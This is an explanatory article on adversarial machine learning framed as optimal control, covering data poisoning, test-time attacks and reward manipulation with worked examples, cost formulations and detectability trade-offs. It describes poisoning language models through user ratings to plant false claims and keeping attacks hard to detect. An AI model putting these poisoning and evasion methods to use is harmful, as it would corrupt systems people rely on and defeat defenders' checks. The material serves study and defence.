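# Adversarial machine learning as optimal control: how attackers trade harm, effort and the risk of detection

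## What are attacks on learning systems, and what is an optimal control problem?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, so an attacker who can influence the data can change the behaviour without breaking into the program. The field grew out of work on spam filters and network security in the early 2000s. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

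Optimal control is a branch of mathematics for finding the best way to steer a system that changes over time. A standard example is sending a rocket to the moon on the least fuel. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) suggested that optimal control might serve as the mathematical foundation for the study of attacks, with the learner as the system and the attacker steering it.

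### Three kinds of attack

In *data poisoning* the attacker changes the data from which the learner learns. For example, a mail service retrains its spam filter partly on users' reports that messages are "spam" or "not spam", so a spammer with many accounts can mark their own mail as harmless. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, reports at least four large attempts of this sort on the Gmail filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Such an attacker sees only whether a test message reached the inbox of an account they control, and nothing of the filter's internals. The attacker can change some fraction of the training examples, here mostly their labels. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless.

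Other poisoners can submit examples but can't choose their labels, as when antivirus software labels the files that people upload to a shared malware database. Some attackers want to reduce the learner's accuracy overall, while others want it to make mistakes on a few chosen inputs and behave normally on the rest. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes research on both aims, which now extends from classical classifiers to large language models.

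In a *test-time attack*, the model is already trained and fixed, and the attacker changes one input so that the model errs on it. In the best-known example, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a classifier of the kind a self-driving car might use misread them. The attacker here can change only the surface of the sign, and the change has to work from different distances and angles and in different lighting. A *white-box* attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which small change will do the most damage. A *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, though Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

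Attackers outside the laboratory seem to spend much less effort than either method implies. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation.

*Reward manipulation* applies to learners that improve by trial and error. The simplest of these is the multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses one of several options (its "arms") and receives a numerical reward. A news site might use one to decide which article to show, with a click as the reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the readers and the learner. Each round, the attacker sees which article the site showed and the resulting reward,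 and may alter the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker cannot choose the article and does not know each article's true popularity. The attacker wants the site to show one particular article almost all the time, and the effort this takes is measured by the total size of the alterations.

In full reinforcement learning, the learner's choices also affect the situations it meets later. The attacker in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) therefore sees the situation as well as the action and the reward, but still changes only the reward.

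Ordinary users can carry out a version of this attack on chatbots, because some companies retrain their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who chooses the prompt and the rating while the model produces the answer. Their experiments on small open models found that ratings alone could plant false claims. This attack could equally be classed as data poisoning, because the three kinds of attack differ in what the attacker manipulates, and a rating is both a reward and a piece of training data.

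Many of the systems above keep learning while in use. Gmail's filter updates as new mail arrives. Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with users, also updated as it received new messages. Attackers can send such a system an input, observe how it responds, and use the result to choose the next input. Control theory has terms for describing this kind of repeated interaction.

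### The vocabulary of optimal control

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines a dynamical system as one whose behaviour changes over time, often in response to outside stimulation. A heated room is an example. It is 15 degrees now, and the family wants it to be 20 when they come home in two hours.

The *state* is what one must know about the system now to predict what it will do next under given inputs. For the room, it is the temperature $x_t$ at hour $t$. The *control input* $u_t$ is what the controller applies at that hour, here the number of degrees the heater warms the room. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. If the room is perfectly insulated, the rule is $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps, here two.

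There are two kinds of cost. The *running cost* applies at every step. For the heater it might be $u_t^2$, so a burst of strong heating adds more to the total than the same warmth delivered gradually. The *terminal cost* applies once, to the final state. Here it could be $\lambda (x_2 - 20)^2$, which grows as the final temperature gets further from the target of 20 degrees. The trade-off weight $\lambda$ sets how much heating the family will use to get closer to that target.

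With $\lambda = 1$, the optimal plan adds 1.67 degrees in each hour and leaves the room at 18.3, with a total running cost of 5.6. With $\lambda = 10$, it adds 2.38 degrees an hour and the room reaches 19.8, but the running cost rises to 11.3. The last degree and a half adds about as much to the running cost as the first three and a third. Much of this comes from the choice of a squared running cost. The optimal plan depends a good deal on which formula is chosen. For example, if the running cost were simply $u_t$, it would make no difference in which hour the heater ran.

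In general form, the controller wants to solve

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \; g_T(x_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t(x_t, u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \;\; u_t \in U_t,$$

starting from a known state $x_0$. Here $g_T$ is the terminal cost, each $g_t$ is a running cost, $f$ is the dynamics and $U_t$ is the set of inputs that the controller can physically or legally use at step $t$.

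The textbook of Liberzon (2011) opens with a driver who wants to bring a car to rest at a given point as fast as possible. The state consists of two numbers, position and velocity, because position alone is not enough to predict where the car will be a second later. The input is the acceleration, which must lie between −1 and 1. The running cost is a constant 1 per unit of time, so the total cost is the time the manoeuvre takes. There is no terminal cost, because the car is required to end at rest at the given point.

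A *policy* is a rule that maps the state the controller observes to an input. A thermostat follows a crude policy, heating when the room is too cold and stopping when it is warm enough. For the two-hour problem with $\lambda = 1$, the best policy adds a third of the missing degrees in the first hour and half of what is still missing in the second. If nothing unexpected happens, it adds 1.67 degrees each hour, just as the fixed plan does. But if somebody leaves a window open and the room is at 14 degrees after the first hour, the fixed plan still adds 1.67 degrees in the second, while the policy adds 3. For an attacker facing random clicks or random mail, a policy is usually more useful than a fixed plan.

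Two classical methods solve such problems. One, dynamic programming, works backward from the last step. For every state the system might be in before that step, it finds the best final input and records the resulting cost. It then uses these costs to choose the best input one step earlier, and repeats this back to the start to produce a complete policy.

Pontryagin's principle assigns a *costate* to each moment, which measures how much a small increase in the state would add to all later costs. Along an optimal path, the input at each moment must minimise the running cost plus the costate multiplied by the change in the state that the input causes. This replaces one large search over whole plans with a small search at each moment.

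Both methods, in their basic form, need the dynamics $f$. A controller who does not know $f$ can prepare for the worst case, as in robust control, or probe the system and learn, as in reinforcement learning. A white-box attacker corresponds to a controller who knows $f$, and a black-box attacker to one who does not.

### False alarms, missed detections and KL divergence

Unlike a heater warming a room, an attacker on a learning system usually has to hide its actions from a defender. The defender uses statistics to judge whether the data look normal or someone has interfered with them.

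A *statistical test* for tampering is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from the observed data whether to raise an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm when nobody has tampered, and a *missed detection* is no alarm when somebody has. Suppose an attacker may have swapped a fair coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time. The defender tosses the coin 100 times and raises the alarm at 59 heads or more. This test gives a false alarm about 4% of the time if the coin is fair, and misses the swap about 38% of the time if it is loaded. Lowering the threshold to 55 heads cuts the missed detections to 13% but raises the false alarms to 18%. With 100 tosses, no threshold makes both error rates small. More tosses or a more heavily loaded coin would allow the defender to reduce both.

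In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) use the running example of a learning system that looks for break-ins on a computer network. They point out that an attacker may try to cause so many errors that the administrator switches the detector off. A defender therefore cannot simply set a low threshold for raising alarms and tolerate the false ones.

The two error rates depend on the threshold and on the number of tosses. It would be convenient to have one number for how different the two coins are in the first place, and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the usual choice (it governs how quickly the errors of the best test can shrink as evidence accumulates). Write $P$ for the distribution of the data under attack and $Q$ for their distribution without it. Then

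$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio of an observation $x$. It is positive when $x$ is more probable under attack than without one, and negative when $x$ is less probable. The divergence is the average of this ratio over data the attack produced, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For the coins, each head adds $\ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182$ to the evidence of tampering, and each tail adds $\ln(0.4/0.5) = -0.223$. The loaded coin gives heads 60% of the time, so the average is $0.6 \times 0.182 - 0.4 \times 0.223 = 0.020$ per toss. The divergence adds up over independent tosses, so 100 tosses give about 2.0. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes the figure per toss slightly, from 0.0201 to 0.0204, which is why mathematicians do not call the divergence a distance.

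If the attacker doubles the coin's bias, so that it lands heads 70% of the time, the divergence per toss rises from 0.020 to 0.082, which makes the coin about four times as conspicuous by this measure.

Something similar should hold for real attacks, at least roughly. More false "not spam" reports move a filter further, but they also take more accounts. Bursztein advises mail services to limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply and to compare each new filter with the previous one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, methods that remove poisoned examples from training data work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data. Barreno and colleagues suspected in 2006 that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. But a gradual attack may take a long time to do any harm, and each extra step gives the defender another observation.

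## How does the proposal turn an attack into a control problem?

An attacker who works gradually must decide how much to change at each step, and a controller makes the same kind of decision. Zhu took the general control problem from the previous section and filled in its parts for four attacks that researchers already knew. The 2018 paper contains no new attack and no experiments. What it offers is the translation:

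| | Poisoning, learner trains once | Poisoning, learner updates item by item | Test-time attack on an image | Reward manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | the trained model | the current model | the image | each arm's number of pulls and average reward, and the arm just chosen |
| Input | a whole training set | the next training item | changes to the pixels | an amount added to the reward |
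| Dynamics | the full training procedure | one update of the model | addition | new averages, then the choice of the next arm |
| Running cost | distance from the clean training set | distance from the clean item, or 1 per step | distance from the original image | squared change, plus a penalty if the arm is the wrong one |
| Terminal cost | distance from a target model, or an infinite penalty for missing the goal | the same | infinite penalty if the label stays the same | none needed |
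| Steps | one | many | one | no fixed end |

### Poisoning the training data

Zhu's example of a learner that trains once is a *support vector machine*, a classifier that separates two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, with a flat boundary. A list of weights $w$ fixes where the boundary lies. Training chooses

$$w_1 = \arg\min_w \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, x_i, y_i) + \rho \|w\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a message described by numbers (word counts, for instance) and $y_i$ is its label. The loss $\ell$ is zero for a message well inside the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the message gets close to the boundary or crosses it. The last term keeps the weights small. For the attacker, this entire calculation is one application of the dynamics $f$. The input $u_0$ is the complete training set, and the initial state drops out because the machine trains from scratch.

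An attacker who can add, delete and rewrite messages at will can choose any training set of any size. The running cost is the distance between the chosen set and the clean one. Zhu does not specify how to measure this distance, which might be the number of altered messages or the sum of the changes to each message.

The terminal cost depends on the attacker's goal. If a model near some target $w^*$ is good enough, the cost can be the distance $\|w_1 - w^*\|$. If the attacker needs exactly $w^*$, Zhu makes the cost zero when $w_1 = w^*$ and infinite otherwise. An attacker who only wants one future message $x^*$ to get through can make the cost zero whenever the model's score for that message, $w_1^\top x^*$, is above some margin, and infinite otherwise. Many models satisfy that condition, so the attacker can aim for whichever takes the least effort.

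The infinite penalty makes meeting the goal a requirement rather than a preference. Any plan that misses the goal has an infinite total cost, so the attacker's problem becomes finding the plan that meets the goal at the lowest total cost. The drawback is that a near miss counts as badly as doing nothing. If no permitted plan meets the goal, all plans have the same infinite cost, and the formulation gives the attacker no guidance.

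A learner that keeps training while in use, such as Gmail's filter, starts from a model $w_0$ and adjusts it for every item:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, x_t, y_t).$$

This is gradient descent, in which the learner takes a step of size $\eta_t$ opposite to the gradient $\nabla \ell$, the direction in which the loss on the new item grows fastest. The state is now the current model, and the attacker's input is the next item with its label. Zhu keeps the same terminal costs and suggests two running costs. One is how much each item differs from the one the learner would otherwise have received. The other is a constant 1 per step, like the cost for Liberzon's driver, which makes the attacker finish in as few steps as possible.

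These two running costs describe quite different attackers. Zhu's workshop slides, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), use the constant cost for an attacker who may send any item up to a fixed size and must reach the target model exactly. This cost does not penalize the attacker for sending items that look unlike ordinary data.

### A two-step example

Suppose a shop's website keeps a score $w$ for a product and updates it each day with that day's rating $y$, on a scale where 0 is typical. The update is

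$$w_{t+1} = 0.5\,w_t + 0.5\,y_t,$$

which is gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$ with a step size of one half. The score starts at 0. Without an attack the ratings would average 0, and the score would stay near there. An attacker can set the rating on two days and wants the score to be 1 at the end. The effort is $y_0^2 + y_1^2$ and the terminal cost is $\lambda (w_2 - 1)^2$.

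After two days the score is $w_2 = 0.25\,y_0 + 0.5\,y_1$. The learner halves the first rating twice and the second only once, so a change on the second day moves the score twice as far. But squared effort, as with the heater, favours spreading the change over both days. The best compromise is to make the second rating twice the first, and reaching a score of $w_2$ this way takes an effort of $3.2\,w_2^2$. The attacker therefore minimises $3.2\,w_2^2 + \lambda(1-w_2)^2$, which gives

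$$w_2 = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 3.2}.$$

| Weight $\lambda$ on the squared miss | First rating | Second rating | Final score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.73 | 1.45 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| 320 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 0.99 | 3.14 |
| infinite (the target is a requirement) | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 3.20 |

Moving the score all the way to 1 takes four times the effort of moving it halfway. No finite weight gets the score to exactly 1, because the squared penalty for a very small miss is less than the effort saved by stopping short. If the terminal cost were $\lambda$ times the miss itself, not its square, any $\lambda$ of 6.4 or more would be enough. Two equal ratings of 1.33 would also bring the score to 1, but with an effort of 3.56, about 11% more than the best plan. The best plan avoids this extra effort by taking the learner's dynamics into account.

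If effort were $|y_0| + |y_1|$ instead, the attacker would do nothing on the first day and send a single rating of 2 on the second.

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, found a long-run counterpart of this formula. Their attacker intercepts a stream of training data and moves each label part of the way from its true value towards a false one. The attacker is penalised for the size of the shift and for the learner's remaining distance from the target. A simple linear learner that receives very large batches settles a fraction $1/(C+1)$ of the way to the target, where $C$ is the weight of the penalty for altering labels relative to that for missing the target. The two-step formula has the same form, with $3.2/\lambda$ in place of $C$.

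The halfway point matters a lot if the learner is a classifier and the attacker wants every label reversed. In this idealised case, the model stays closer to the truth than to the target while $C$ is above 1 and classifies everything correctly, but once $C$ falls below 1 it classifies everything wrongly. A small change in how much effort the attacker is willing to make can therefore greatly change the harm, even though the model's weights change smoothly.

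### Changing an image or a reward

In a test-time attack the model stays fixed, so Zhu treats the image as the state. The control input is the list of changes to the pixels, which must keep every pixel at a valid brightness. The dynamics add these changes to the old image to produce the new one. The running cost is the distance between the two images. The terminal cost, the only part of the problem that involves the model, is infinite if the model gives both images the same label.

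This is a rather simple control problem. Zhu finds the problem more interesting when the attacker acts several times and the order of the actions matters. For example, cropping a picture and then rotating it generally gives a different result from rotating it first, so an attacker who edits images this way has to plan the sequence.

Reward manipulation is inherently sequential. In the news-site example, the state is everything a standard bandit program uses: how often the site has shown each article, the average reward each has earned, and the article it has just shown. Zhu's example is the *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, which picks the arm with the highest average reward plus a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often. The attacker's input is a number $u_t$ added to the reward. If rewards are clicks, the constraint set must limit the attacker to turning a click into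 a non-click or the reverse. The learner then updates its averages and picks the next article. Because readers' clicks are random, the state is random too.

Zhu's running cost for round $t$ is

$$g_t = u_t^2 + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[I_t \neq i^*],$$

where $I_t$ is the arm the learner chose, $i^*$ is the arm the attacker wants, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The weight $\lambda$ works as an exchange rate. With $\lambda = 4$, one round spent on the wrong article costs the attacker as much as altering one reward by 2.

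The harm is in the running cost because it happens in every round. A news site has no last round. Even if it had one, a terminal cost would count only the final state, and the attacker could satisfy it by attacking only shortly before the end. The attacker's chosen article need not be the least popular one, so the attacker's aim isn't simply the opposite of the learner's.

The learner has already chosen its arm by the time the attacker alters the reward, so the change can only help the attacker in later rounds. In the 2019 slides, Zhu applies the penalty to the *next* arm instead, which makes the link between the altered reward and the learner's choice easier to see. He also uses the absolute size of the change rather than its square.

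*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) moved the harm into the running cost for poisoned training data too. The learner is in use while it learns, so a bad model does damage at every step. The cost of each step is $\lambda$ times the harm term plus the size of the change to that step's data item. The attacker minimises the sum of these costs over an unlimited future, with later steps counting for less.

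### Where the costs came from

The idea of penalizing an attacker for changes is older than the control view. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gives a spammer a gain for each spam message that passes the filter and a penalty for each feature of the message that the spammer alters. The spammer looks for the set of alterations that gets the message through with the smallest total penalty, and makes them only if that total is less than the gain. The filter's owner then adapts to the altered spam.

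In that model, the penalty for altering a message had little to do with avoiding detection. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer won't alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. The filter was the detector, so getting past it meant avoiding detection.

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, focused on the order of play. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it before responding. Here the mail provider is the leader and commits to a filter. The senders then change their messages, with a penalty that grows with the square of how far each message is from the original.

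Data poisoning reverses the roles. The attacker moves first by supplying the data, and the learner responds by training on them. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote this as a *two-level* (or bilevel) optimisation problem, meaning one that contains another optimisation problem as a constraint:

$$\min_{D} \; R_A(\hat\theta) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta O_L(D, \theta).$$

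The attacker chooses a training set $D$ at the upper level, and the learner trains on $D$ at the lower level by minimising its objective $O_L$. The attacker's risk $R_A$ measures how far the learned model $\hat\theta$ falls short of the attacker's aim, and the effort $E_A$ measures how far $D$ departs from the original set $D_0$.

Zhu's one-step control problem is the same problem in other symbols. Write $u_0$ for $D$ and $w_1$ for $\hat\theta$. Then $R_A$ is the terminal cost $g_1$, $E_A$ is the running cost $g_0$, and the whole lower level becomes the dynamics:

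$$\min_{u_0} \; g_1(w_1) + g_0(u_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 = f(u_0).$$

Zhu points out the equivalence and calls it unsurprising. Even the infinite penalty was already in the 2015 paper, where Mei and Zhu used it to force the slope of a fitted line to change sign.

Mei and Zhu had also shown that an attacker can succeed with less effort by optimising the attack. In one experiment, they used measurements of 1,600 wines and a hypothetical attacker who wanted to train a support vector machine to link quality only to alcohol content. A simple attack, which moved each wine separately to the nearest point that would suit the target model, succeeded with an effort of 515 on the paper's scale, while the optimised attack needed 370.

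### Effort as a stand-in for detectability

In the abstract of the 2018 paper, Zhu derives the control costs from the attacker's goals "to do harm and be hard to detect". The formulas include harm, but in place of detectability they all use effort, measured as a distance, a count of altered items, a squared change or the number of steps. None of them includes a defender, a statistical test or a false-alarm rate.

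Mei and Zhu had stated the assumption more openly, writing that an attacker may prefer small manipulations "to evade detection". This is a reasonable first guess, since an attacker who changes nothing cannot be caught. But "small" can mean several things, and their example of a frozen lake shows how much the choice of meaning matters.

The data were the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to them slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to hide the trend by altering the recorded numbers. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters nearly every year a little. For this slope, the paper's formula implies changes of at most about 5 days, downward in the early years and upward in the later ones. The best attack alters only the final year if effort is instead the sum of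 the absolute changes, and it then has to add about 170 days of ice to that year.

Each attack is optimal for its own measure of effort, and both produce a flat line. A person looking through the records would probably spot the second at once but might never notice the first. Mei and Zhu also noticed this, and suggested that analysts facing the second kind of attacker should check the most extreme items.

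How noticeable a change is also depends on how much the clean data vary, which does not affect the effort. In the two-step example, a rating of 1.6 would attract no attention if ordinary ratings ranged from −5 to 5. If they never went outside −0.1 to 0.1, even the lower-effort attack's 0.4 would stand out.

Researchers use these costs mostly because they are easy to work with. Zhu describes the usual distances in test-time attacks as convenient surrogates, and Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), calls the common cost functions "highly stylized". Computer-vision researchers adopted simple measures of pixel change because a tight enough limit on them keeps the noise invisible to people. Security researchers tend to use slightly different measures, a difference Vorobeychik attributes more to the habits of the two fields than to any analysis of real threats.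 In malware detection, researchers widely understand that such measures miss the attacker's actual constraint that the altered program must still do its damage.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) still uses this form for attacks on learners that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. The attacker minimises the learner's real performance plus $\lambda$ times the gap between the poisoned model and the true one. Although the title calls the attack "stealthy", the objective only penalises this gap and does not include a detector.

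### What the control view adds

Zhu hoped the proposal would provide methods for attackers as well as a common vocabulary. Control theory could offer efficient methods to a white-box attacker who can treat many small steps as continuous motion, and reinforcement learning could offer approximate methods to a black-box attacker. The same mathematics describes a teacher who picks examples to help a student learn, so results about attacks could apply to teaching, and vice versa.

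The benefit of the control view is doubtful for one-step attacks. Zhu acknowledges that control researchers have paid little attention to one-step problems and may not have many algorithms to offer. The 2019 slides include the line "One-step control is not control", which Zhu credits to Steve Wright, next to a warning that a good conceptual framework "doesn't mean easy to compute". Wright's remark applies to the poisoned support vector machine and to the single change to an image. In both cases, the control view gives new names to a problem that researchers could already write down.

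Still, what counts as one step is partly a matter of choice. A language model trains on a data set that its developers fix in advance, which looks like the batch case, but training consists of a very large number of small updates. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, treated those updates as the dynamics and the model's parameters as the state. They did so for a benign purpose, to select the training text that would make a model learn fastest. The input is a score for each piece of text, which stays the same throughout training, and Pontryagin's principle gives conditions that the best scores must satisfy. Pre-training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the selected text went about twice as fast.

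This seems to me the best evidence that the translation can produce a method as well as a description.

Gu and colleagues relied on several approximations, though. They solved the conditions only for a small stand-in model on a small sample of the text, then trained another model to predict the scores for the rest.

The approximations were necessary because, as Zhu concedes, the dynamics of real learners are usually complicated and highly nonlinear. The two-step example is easy because the attacker controls only the rating $y$, which enters the update linearly. Suppose the learner instead predicts $y$ from a feature $x$ by the rule $y \approx wx$, and the attacker chooses both $x$ and $y$. The update becomes $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta(x_t w_t - y_t)x_t$. The products $x_t^2 w_t$ and $x_t y_t$ make it nonlinear, so the simple formula for the best plan no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues say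 that the dynamics are nonlinear in all cases of practical interest.

Faster computation has since made this less of an obstacle. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a way to calculate how a small change to the training data would affect the model after a full training run. A poisoning attack based on it outperformed the best earlier one by an order of magnitude. However, the attacker must rerun the training many times, and can't do that exactly without knowing the learner's update rule.

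Zhu also concedes that the total cost has to be a sum over the steps. Effort adds up this way, but suspicion may not. If a defender checks only the average of a week's ratings, changes of +1 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday cancel out, but they take as much effort as two changes in the same direction. An attacker can account for this by including in the state a running record of whatever the defender checks, but this makes the problem larger and requires the attacker to know what the defender checks.

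The remaining limit is that the formulation contains very little game theory. The learner always follows its update rule, and no defender reacts to the attack. Suppose the shop in the two-step example starts to discard any rating above 1.5 without the attacker knowing. The attacker who planned ratings of 0.8 and 1.6 loses the second one, and the score stops at 0.4, lower than the attack that took much less effort would have achieved. An attacker who knew about the new rule would send 1.0 and 1.5 and reach the target with an effort of 3.25, hardly more than before. The control problem can treat a fixed defence that the attacker knows as part of the dynamics, but it does not include a defender who acts as a second player and changes the rule in response.

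Later work has begun to include that player again. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), an attacker flips labels and the learner retrains on them. This exchange provably converges to a Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) begins with a repeated game and turns it into a control problem. A leader plays against a follower that learns by the UCB rule. The leader cannot edit the follower's rewards, but its legal moves determine them. It first plays moves that give one of the follower's actions high rewards, which raises the follower's average for that action. It then switches to moves that suit itself better while the follower keeps choosing the same action. This deception does not benefit the leader in every game, and it relies on a follower that does not consider why its rewards have changed.

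## How is the best attack computed when the learner updates step by step?

A *greedy* attacker chooses each item to bring the learner as close as possible to the target after the next update. An attacker who looks ahead may accept slower progress now if it makes later updates more effective. Looking ahead takes much more computation, because the attacker has to compare whole sequences of items, and the benefit depends heavily on the learner. Zhu's group studied this for different learners in three studies between 2018 and 2020.

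### Reaching a target model in the fewest steps

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, studied a learner that fits a linear model by gradient descent. It predicts the label $y$ of an item with features $x$ as $w^\top x$, and then corrects its weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,(y_t - w_t^\top x_t)\,x_t.$$

The attacker (or teacher, since the mathematics is the same) knows this rule and the starting weights, and aims to reach a target $w^*$ exactly in the fewest steps. It may use any item with $\|x\| \le 1$ and $|y| \le 1$.

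They compared the optimal sequence with two simpler methods. One is the greedy method, which Liu and colleagues had proposed in 2017. The other moves the weights in a straight line towards the target, as far as possible at each step. On three fairly easy tasks the greedy method needed 20 to 58% more steps than the optimal one. On a second set of tasks, in which the weights have to turn through a right angle and also change in length, the difference was much larger:

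| Length of the weights, start → target | Optimal | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 148 steps | 161 | 233 |
| 4 → 2 | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| 8 → 4 | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| 16 → 8 | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

(Lessard and colleagues list these tasks the other way round, with the weights doubling in length. The learner cannot lengthen its weights that fast, and the last task would take more than 38,000 steps, so the start and target were probably swapped.)

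The greedy method does badly because this learner shortens its weights much more easily than it lengthens them. To shorten weights of length $r$, the attacker sends an item pointing directly against them, with a label of 1. The learner predicts $-r$, so its error is $1 + r$ and the weights move inward by $\eta(1+r)$. To lengthen the weights, the attacker needs a label higher than the prediction. Longer weights give higher predictions, but the label cannot go above 1, so the item's features must be very small. The best item moves the weights outward by only $\eta/(4r)$. At a length of 8, an inward step is almost 300 times as long as an outward one.

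The greedy attacker takes the large inward steps first, because they reduce the distance to the target fastest. This leaves the weights pointing in the right direction but too short, and their squared length can increase by only about $\eta/2$ per step, which is 0.005 here. Growing from a length of 3.4 back to 8 would take about 10,500 steps, nearly all of the greedy total in the last row. The straight line has a milder form of the same problem, because it passes within 7.2 of the origin and takes about 2,550 steps to get back to 8. The optimal sequence turns the weights towards the target while they shrink. It has only 346 steps, so the length can never have dropped below about 7.9.

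To find such a sequence, Lessard and colleagues let the step size $\eta$ go to zero, so that the many small updates become continuous motion:

$$\dot w = (y - w^\top x)\,x.$$

A travel time replaces the number of steps, which is approximately the travel time divided by $\eta$. For one task, the travel time is 1.52, which gives an estimate of 1,520 steps at $\eta = 0.001$, compared with 1,499 from the exact method.

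Pontryagin's principle then requires the attacker, at each moment, to send the item $(x, y)$ that minimises $(y - w^\top x)(p^\top x)$. The costate $p$ measures how much a small change in each weight would add to the remaining time, so this expression is the rate at which the remaining time changes. Along an optimal path its minimum must equal −1, because the remaining time falls by one second every second. The costate changes according to $\dot p = (p^\top x)\,x$.

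The expression in this condition is linear in $y$, so the attacker can always use a label at the limit of the permitted range. Lessard and colleagues also proved that some optimal path stays in the plane through the origin, the starting weights and the target, so the problem has only two dimensions even when the model has a thousand weights.

The principle doesn't give the costate at the start, so one can guess it, follow the equations forward, see where the path ends and adjust the guess. Even a path that ends at the target may not be the fastest, because the principle gives a necessary condition but not a sufficient one. For one pair of start and target, two paths satisfied the condition but took different times.

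Solving the continuous problem numerically on a grid of time points took 2 to 4 seconds on a laptop, whatever the step size. The exact method, which treats every item as a separate unknown, took 59 seconds for the 1,499-step sequence and 310 seconds for one of 2,570 steps. However, turning the continuous solution back into a list of items isn't trivial.

Both methods also produce a fixed plan. Small numerical errors build up as the learner updates, so the real weights drift from the planned ones. Dynamic programming would give a policy that corrects for this, but it has to solve the problem for every possible set of weights. Lessard and colleagues suggested computing the path once and then repeatedly steering the learner back to it.

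### Forecasts and the Riccati recursion

For some systems the best policy has an exact formula. Chen and Zhu's *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* studies one of these, an autoregressive model, which predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values. The attacker nudges the environment that the model observes, without changing the model itself, so that the forecasts follow a path the attacker has chosen. The state is therefore the environment's recent history. The attacker minimizes the squared gap between each forecast and its target, plus an effort term equal to $\lambda$ times the square of each nudge. A larger $\lambda$ describes a more cautious attacker.

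Suppose a forecaster in the insulated room predicts that the temperature in an hour will be the same as now, and an attacker with a hidden heater wants the forecasts to be one degree higher. Let $e$ be the remaining gap between the forecast and the attacker's target, and $u$ the part of it that the attacker closes this hour. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's penalty for each hour is $e^2 + 10u^2$.

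Suppose the attacker already knows that a gap of $e$ next hour will lead to a total cost of $S e^2$ from then on. The best action now minimises $10u^2 + S(e-u)^2$, which gives

$$u = \frac{S}{10+S}\,e.$$

Substituting this back in gives the total cost of a gap one hour earlier. It is again a number times $e^2$, and the new number is

$$S_{\text{now}} = 1 + \frac{10\,S}{10+S}.$$

This is a *Riccati recursion*, which is dynamic programming reduced to updating one number. It starts at the last forecast, where $S = 1$ because nothing comes afterwards, and works backward:

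| Forecasts still to influence | $S$ | Share of the gap to close this hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.91 | 16% |
| 3 | 2.60 | 21% |
| 4 | 3.07 | 23% |
| very many | 3.70 | 27% |

A greedy attacker treats every hour as if it were the last and always closes 9% of the gap. Over a long attack that starts one degree short, its total cost is 6.2, compared with 3.7 for the optimal rule. The greedy attacker does worse because it counts only the benefit to the next forecast, although a degree of heating stays in the room and improves every later one.

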